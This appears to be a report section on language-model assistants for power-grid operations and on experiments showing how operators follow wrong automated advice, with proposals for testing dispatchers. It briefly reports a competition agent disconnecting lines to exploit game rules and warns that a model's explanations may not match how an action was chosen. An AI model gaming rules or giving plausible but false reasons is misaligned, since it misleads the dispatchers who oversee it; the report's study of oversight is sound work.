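TenneT's dispatchers had to judge each plan from tables of line loadings. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can describe a plan in ordinary sentences and answer questions about it. By 2026 several grid companies and laboratories had built assistants on such models. Most look up documents, summarise alarms or run studies. Those that propose switching or redispatch still appear to be research prototypes.

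### CAISO's outage reviews

CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, uses a language-model assistant to review planned outages. Owners of lines and power plants need permission to take equipment out of service, and CAISO's staff check how each outage would affect the rest of the grid. Europe's 2021 grid split, which began at a substation with one line out as planned, shows why these checks matter. CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role receives about 700 new requests a day. Reviewing them takes around 40 hours of staff time, or about three and a half minutes each.

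These figures come from Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, which summarises a 2026 conference panel that included CAISO. The article is partly advertising, since its author is a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that built the assistant. The assistant, Genie, consists of several agents:

- One checks the next day's requests every night, compares them with past outages, and writes a report that flags anomalies.
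- Another answers questions about operating procedures and past data, with citations.
- A third monitors critical outages and sends alerts as conditions change.
- Others combine these functions when an event triggers them.

Genie also reads the free-form notes attached to requests and looks for terms from CAISO's dictionary, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. It suggests what a reviewer should look at, and neither account mentions it proposing switching or redispatch. Reviewers make the final decision and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. Khuhro writes that people can trace every answer, but doesn't say what Genie records or how long it keeps those records.

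The nightly analysis covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one second each. When the panel discussed how to test for critical events that a model misses, part of the answer was that people provide a second line of defence. That holds only if they keep examining the requests that Genie did not flag, but reviewers who read everything as carefully as before will save little time.

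Latitude Media reported that CAISO's first measure of success in the pilot was review time. Reviewers could improve that measure the most by skipping the requests Genie hadn't flagged. A better test would be to include some faulty requests that Genie had passed as normal and count how many the reviewers found.

### What other assistants read and record

*View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), a set of slides from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, presents aLLarMa, an assistant that answers questions about alarms, and Raphson, an assistant that sets up and runs planning studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes pypowsybl-mcp, which RTE built to let language models operate its simulation software.

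| Assistant | Reads | Produces | Who approves | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (CAISO) | Outage requests, past outages, procedures | Flags, reports, alerts, answers with citations | Outage reviewers | Traceable answers, but no details of the log |
| aLLarMa (EPRI) | Live and stored alarms, network data | Tables, explanations, basic suggested actions | Not specified | A results table beside each explanation, but no log described |
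| Raphson (EPRI) | Grid models, local files, notes from earlier sessions | Simulations, charts, reports | An engineer, who approves the scope of work and reviews the results | A record of decisions is a design goal |
| pypowsybl-mcp (RTE) | Grid models, simulation results | Simulations and filtered results, which an agent summarises | In the planned workflow, an expert approves the plan and each new round of work | A script for repeating the study |

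EPRI says that aLLarMa's design eliminates hallucinations (statements a language model makes up), partly by keeping the operational data separate from the model. The design may well prevent invented alarms, but it is less clear how it would stop the model from misjudging which of fifty real alarms matters most.

RTE's program has a different weak point, which is its filter for study results. A full N-1 study can produce more results than a language model can process at once, so the program removes limit violations classified as unimportant before passing the rest to the model. Users can still ask for the details, but someone who reads only the summary depends on the filter as well as the model.

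### Few tools propose actions

In 2024 NREL, a US government laboratory, called its eGridGPT project the first research on using language models for control-room decisions. The project aimed to combine a language model with a detailed grid simulation and give dispatchers recommendations, according to *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), which the laboratory published under its new name, NLR. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) presented an alarm dashboard. The obstacles Choi lists include a lack of training data, because confidentiality agreements protect data from real grids.

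PNNL has designed agents that would go further by looking for overloads and voltage problems, checking what the power plants can do, and rerunning the contingency analysis with a recommended action in place. Khuhro describes this architecture but gives no results from dispatchers using it. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, is more cautious. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes that the company is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*. PJM already uses an AI tool, but to review applications to connect new power plants.

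Research prototypes propose actions. *Grid-Agent* (2025) looks for violations of grid limits and proposes topology changes, battery schedules and demand reductions, but its developers call it an exploration rather than a finished product. *Large Language Model as An Operator* (2025), which has a co-author from Beijing's electricity company, uses a language model to write voltage-control strategies for local distribution grids.

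GridDebugAgent, a prototype in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), shows how such a tool can work. It diagnoses a fault, tries an action in a simulator, reads the result and tries again, up to 50 times. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds that the voltage is now too high at two buses, and lowers the generator settings. A dispatcher could follow that sequence more easily than the bare output of a competition agent. But approving only the disconnection would leave the voltage too high.

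### How well language models do on grid tasks

*Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models* (Ravichandran, 2025), an early test on the L2RPN grids, found that language-model agents did better in situations that required exploring options but struggled to run the grid in steady state. Limited computing power restricted the choice of model and the length of the tests, so the results are probably a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

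Later projects combined language models with reinforcement learning. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) did this on the 36- and 118-substation competition grids. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a language model and a separately designed neural network together choose each topology action. If a dispatcher asked the language model for its reasons, the answer would come from only one of the two parts that made the choice.

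Access to a simulator makes a very large difference. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) gave five models 150 multiple-choice questions about a local distribution grid, first with only a written description and then with software that calculates the best way to run it:

| Model | Correct without the software | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 46.0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | 44.7% | 100% |
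| Composer 2.5 | 44.7% | 97.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 41.3% | 98.7% |

Across all five models, wrong answers fell from 411 out of 750 to 6. The models had also written out their reasoning in the first condition, and more than half of those arguments led to a wrong answer. However, these questions had calculable answers, and answering them is easier than finding a good remedy.

*RestoreBench* (2026) tests seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a task closer to repair work. The models get 46 descriptions of a 118-bus grid for which the power-flow calculation fails to reach a solution, and they have to change the grid until it does. Plain chatbots generally had the lowest success rate, while agents that could use tools did better. Teams of agents took longer to run. Success here means that the calculation works again. A dispatcher would consider that a minimum, because a solved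 power flow can still contain overloaded lines.

Training on grid problems also helps. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), actions from a language model with no extra training for the task failed a full power-flow calculation in half of the scenarios. Training the model on solutions to a simplified version of the problem reduced failures to a small fraction of scenarios. An ordinary neural network failed least often, but it can't explain its actions. In scenarios where all the trained methods succeeded, the language model typically had the smallest voltage problems when trained further on preferred solutions.

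*PowerAtlas* (2026) describes a case in which training made a small language model's plan far better but its remaining errors much harder to see. The model had to schedule five power plants and 37 computing tasks. Before training, it returned an empty schedule, which anyone would notice. After training, it returned a schedule that looked complete and had sensible settings for all five plants, but the plan left 108.9 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, omitted three tasks and cost 1.57 times as much as the best solution.

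Nobody appears to have measured how often language models give convincing explanations for wrong or infeasible grid actions. The closest substitute is the error rates above, which range from under 1% to over 50%, depending mainly on whether the model can use a simulator.

### What a written reason adds

A competition agent might output only "split substation 16". A language model could add that line 1 is at 114% of its limit, that the split will bring it down to 86%, and that the dispatcher should undo the split in the evening. The dispatcher would then have three claims to check, though a one-step simulation does not look far enough ahead to test the third. The dispatcher can also ask the language model what happens if line 2 fails.

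A language model's explanation can be accurate but still mislead by leaving something out. In the quiet hour of the worked example, a model might advise keeping the split because both lines are at only about 36% of their limits. That figure is correct, but the split still fails N-1. Checking the stated numbers would not reveal the failure, so the dispatcher, or preferably the software, also needs to run a fixed set of checks, starting with N-1, regardless of what the explanation mentions.

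The reason a language model gives for an action may also have nothing to do with how the software chose it. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), an optimiser decides which measuring devices to restore after a disaster, and a language model then explains the decision. The researchers compared these explanations with reasons written by people. Agreement is a good sign that an explanation makes sense to an expert, but it doesn't show that the explanation matches the optimiser's calculation, which was finished before the language model wrote anything.

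*GridMind* (2025), from Argonne National Laboratory, leaves every calculation to conventional software and checks the results before the language model interprets them. This division of labour makes the agent less likely to fabricate numbers, though the paper goes too far in saying it ensures that the agent doesn't. The checks apply to the calculation and not to the language model's sentences about it, so the model could still attach a correct number to the wrong line or give a false cause for an overload.

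The KAIST agent disconnected overloaded lines to exploit the game's reconnection rules. A language model asked to explain such a move would probably give the plausible but false reason that the agent was protecting the line, and a dispatcher might accept it.

Even when the same language model chooses an action and explains it, nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that led to the choice. It is safest for dispatchers to treat the explanation as a set of claims to test. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) similarly examines whether agents support their claims with evidence and whether they stop looking for dangerous failures too early.

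### Who checks, and what they could reconstruct

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to measure how well dispatchers check a language model's advice. EPRI plans pilots with utilities to measure accuracy, trust and effects on operations. Picault and Goubet plan user studies and focus groups at RTE on usefulness, explainability and control. Neither description mentions deliberately planting errors in the advice to see whether dispatchers catch them.

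Studies of other users suggest what to measure in dispatchers. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) recruited 30 people online and paid them a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones, which is the right behavior to reward. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they verified everything a language model wrote, yet accepted its summaries uncritically. Asking dispatchers whether they check the advice would therefore not be enough.

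Grid companies may not be able to find out afterwards either. In October 2026, an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, but the table above gives it some support because only RTE's program has a clearly described way to repeat the work.

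If a dispatcher approved a bad switching action that an assistant had recommended, investigators looking for the cause would need the grid data from that moment, the model version, every simulation it ran with the results, the exact text on the screen, and a record of what the dispatcher opened before approving. Asking the model again is a poor substitute for these records because it may give a different answer. RTE's script would let investigators repeat the simulations, but it would not show why the model chose them or whether the dispatcher had looked at the results.

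## Experiments in which automated advice was wrong

No published experiment appears to have given grid dispatchers, or students on a grid simulator, advice that the experimenters knew to be wrong. TenneT's evaluation left that case out, and PNNL did not publish which of the ACAT recommendations that its engineer ignored were bad. The best evidence therefore comes from other control-room tasks, mostly simulated ones with students as operators.

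### The nearest grid experiment

In *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC* (2009), Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues tested two new displays on seven grid professionals from three utilities in Washington State. One mapped the overloads that each possible failure would cause. The other helped identify unreliable measurements. In each experiment, some participants had the display and the others worked without it. Two experts rated all of them from recordings.

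The researchers thought a scenario with faulty data was the ideal test of the measurement display, and participants said the display helped them recognise a bad reading. They therefore probably faced wrong information, though not wrong advice. Median ratings were higher among participants who had this display and lower among those who had the map. Neither difference in overall performance was significant, but seven people could hardly have produced a significant one. Even if everyone with a display had outscored everyone without it, an exact two-sided rank test would have given p = 2/35 (0.057) at best.

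Two participants' results in the map experiment are more informative than the averages, because they show that a test has to measure both whether people understand the problem and whether they choose a good action. One participant had the map and correctly identified the most dangerous failure, the loss of a double line. But after this participant's redispatch, that failure would still have loaded one line to 150% of its limit and would have newly overloaded another. A second participant, who didn't have the map, closed the standard table of failures after a few seconds and never recognised the most dangerous one. Worried instead about losing a power plant, this participant started two others and cut off some customers, which the participant later admitted was unnecessary, but left the grid more secure than anyone else did.

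### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the aid missed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a dispatcher approves a split that violates N-1 because the assistant proposed it. An omission error is missing a problem because the computer did not flag it, as when a dispatcher overlooks an overload because the task list is empty.

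Commission and omission errors are both forms of over-reliance, but they need different tests. Experimenters provoke commission errors by having the assistant make a bad proposal, and omission errors by creating a problem on the grid that the assistant doesn't mention. Participants in the 2009 experiment suggested a menu of the five most critical failures, which would save time but make operators more likely to miss the sixth. Most of the evidence below concerns commission errors.

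### A wrong diagnosis after eighteen right ones

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but when a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm went off, and the participant had to find the cause and order the right repair. Participants also had to record a carbon dioxide value every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

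The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and they differed in what else it did:

- nothing more
- list the actions to take
- carry out those actions itself once the student confirmed

All the students trained for several hours and passed a test on the procedures. The researchers told the students who had an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the 19th wrong.

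| Group | Students who got the nineteenth fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Altogether 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 without one solved the same fault.

The aid was still useful. While it was right, students who had it ordered the correct repair first time in about 100% of cases, compared with 91% for those without it. If the aid is wrong in a share *q* of cases, and people then get 57% right, their overall accuracy is roughly

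(1 − *q*) × 100% + *q* × 57%

This stays above 91% until *q* reaches about 21%. An aid that is wrong one time in twenty would therefore reduce the total number of mistakes. But the calculation gives every mistake equal weight, and on a power grid the harm from one wrong switching action could outweigh the benefit of many slightly better ones.

### Why checking does not always help

Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked it. Of the 18 who followed it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The researchers could tell because the readings that could confirm or contradict a diagnosis were hidden until the student clicked on them.

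Students who caught the error looked at each reading for longer once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it looked for no longer than usual.

In the second experiment, with 88 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the students had responded to the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked them what the readings had been. Eleven students had followed the aid. Six of them had skipped necessary checks. The other five had made all the checks, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which the aid's diagnosis would have led them to expect, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed the aid anyway, and couldn't give a clear reason.

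Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had done all the necessary checks, though these numbers are small. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Fallon plans to log which displays dispatchers open, and by that measure all 16 students would have counted as careful.

### The effect of seeing the aid fail

The second experiment also varied the students' experience with the aid. Half of them saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before the final error.

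| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The earlier failure made a significant difference, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eleven errors in total. The number of correct diagnoses in between did not make a significant difference.

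An early failure sharply reduced the students' trust in the aid, and their trust recovered only slowly as the aid continued to be right. They checked thoroughly throughout, opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. Trust ratings, which both PNNL and TenneT collected, are therefore a poor guide to how carefully people check.

The practical lesson for grid companies is to let dispatchers see an assistant fail during their training. A warning alone is less effective, since every student in these experiments had received one.

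### Do experts do better?

The rate at which people follow wrong advice varies widely. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies with a similar life-support task, in which the rates were 21% and 75%. None of these participants had a senior dispatcher's years of experience.

Experience seems to reduce the effect of wrong advice but not eliminate it. When an AI gave radiologists a wrong result, accuracy fell from about 80% to 22% among the less experienced and to 45% among the very experienced, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a smaller gap for decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and people recruited online 76%. A control group that saw no suggestions made some of the same mistakes, but significantly fewer.

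The form of the advice may matter too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who got wrong advice did worse than those with no aid, even though they could feel that the aircraft's behavior didn't match the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing. This gives some support to tools like GridOptions, which present evidence on several plans instead of recommending one. But in Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, the type of aid made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis, though with groups of 14 the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

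### Advice in a simulated chemical plant

A simulated formaldehyde plant offers a closer match to a control room, with 80 possible alarms and written procedures. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. They had an hour of training and then an hour for three scenarios, such as a failed nitrogen valve. The four groups had increasing amounts of support:

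1. procedures on paper and alarms in no order of importance
2. procedures on paper and alarms ranked by importance
3. ranked alarms and procedures on screen
4. the same as group 3, plus recommendations from an AI

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 47 participants with and without the AI. It reports that the AI reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness. Equipment failed in the scenarios, but the researchers don't appear to have made the AI's advice wrong on purpose, so the experiment is evidence about how advice affects people's work, not about whether they catch mistakes.

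Many participants with access to the AI preferred the on-screen procedures. Some who tried to follow both thought that the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. If the advice was sound, they relied on it too little. Others turned to the AI only when they had no time to work through a procedure, which was also when they were least able to check its advice. Dispatchers might well use an AI assistant in the same way.

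### What carries over to dispatchers

Dispatchers can simulate an action before taking it, which is an important advantage over the students in the life-support experiments. The result is also easier to read, since a line at 115% in a red cell is harder to overlook than a nitrogen flow that is too low.

Evidence from a very different task suggests that people over-rely on AI advice less when it is easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong, and some of them also saw the AI's path highlighted. The highlighting reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy or medium ones, probably because following a marked path through a hard maze is much less work than finding one. A simulation similarly lets a dispatcher check a switching action without working out the flows.

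Simulating an assistant's proposal to check it is a limited safeguard, for two reasons. First, people skip checks that take effort. In the life-support experiment, the most complex faults required students to intervene in the system and watch what happened, but students with the most automated aid often skipped this step. Software could run the simulation automatically, but the dispatcher would still have to take in the result. Second, most assistants, like Baidu's 2020 agent, have already simulated their own proposals, so repeating the simulation will seldom expose a bad one.

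Time pressure also differs. The students with an aid needed only 20 to 30 seconds on average to order the correct repair. Someone choosing a plan for the next day has far longer, so the error rates from these experiments may overstate how often people would err with a tool like GridOptions. The rates may be about right for a dispatcher dealing with an overloaded line and several alarms.

Rare failures are hard to reproduce in an experiment. The aid in the first life-support experiment failed after 18 correct diagnoses, all within one day, whereas a good grid assistant might be right for months. An experiment of a few hours can't show how months of correct advice affect people's attention. Participants also expect trouble in a simulator. One of the professionals in the 2009 grid experiment said so, and Greitzer and colleagues thought this expectation had led people to act when they normally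 would have waited. Dispatchers might therefore miss errors on an ordinary shift that they would catch in a simulator.

### What a grid test would need

The experimenters should calculate how serious each planted error is beforehand, since expert ratings may not be consistent enough. In the 2009 map experiment, the correlation between the two raters was only 0.52. A mild error might load an overhead line to 103% after a failure. A serious one might break the N-1 rule when a safe alternative was available, and a severe one might start a cascade. The results should list the three levels separately, because missing a few mild errors is much less worrying than missing one severe error.

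Most of the advice should be good. Vasconcelos used 30 test questions and made the AI wrong on 6 of them, in random positions. With the same mix, four imaginary dispatchers might perform as follows:

| Dispatcher | Accepts, out of 30 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | Good advice rejected, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Judges perfectly | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects six proposals at random | 24 | 4.8 on average | 4.8 on average |
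| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The perfect judge and the random one have the same acceptance rate and differ only in the last two columns. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) uses the same two measures for people who write with the help of a language model.

A comparison group should face the same situations without advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, define over-reliance as trusting AI advice when one would have decided better alone, so identifying it requires knowing how people decide alone. The test should also include problems that the assistant fails to mention. The experimenters should stop the simulation right after a decision, as the life-support researchers did, and ask, for instance, which line would be most heavily loaded. The answer would show whether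 the dispatcher had taken in the result or only opened it.

Sample size is the biggest practical difficulty. Even if all eight GridOptions users caught one planted error each, their true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. If one of the eight missed the error, the upper limit would be 47%. Stronger conclusions need many more people:

| To show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below | Dispatchers needed, if each sees one error and none misses it |
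|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Testing each dispatcher on several pieces of wrong advice has limited benefit. Five errors for each of the eight dispatchers would lower the limit to about 7% if all 40 decisions were independent. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person, the 40 decisions would be equivalent to only about 22 independent ones, and the limit would be roughly 13%. The first error also changes how people behave. In the second life-support experiment, 20% of students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong advice, compared with 5% of those who had. The second to fifth errors would therefore measure how well dispatchers perform after seeing the assistant fail, so results for the first error should be reported separately.

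Comparing two interfaces would take even more people. An experiment with one error per person would need very roughly 65 dispatchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 20% to 5%.

One way around this is to spread the errors over time. Hunter and colleagues propose that organisations test whether staff recognise mistakes in AI advice by running "reliance drills" as a standard part of risk management. A grid company could plant one bad plan per dispatcher per month in its day-ahead tool, with a safeguard to keep the plan from reaching the real grid. Eight dispatchers would encounter 64 errors in eight months. These would still not be 64 independent results, but the errors would be rare and would occur during ordinary work. The dispatchers would also get experience of the tool failing.

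A larger experiment would need dispatchers from several companies and a realistic test setting. Enlit World's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe’s energy transition* describes a facility planned with TenneT that would simulate realistic grid conditions and support studies of how people and AI make control-room decisions together.
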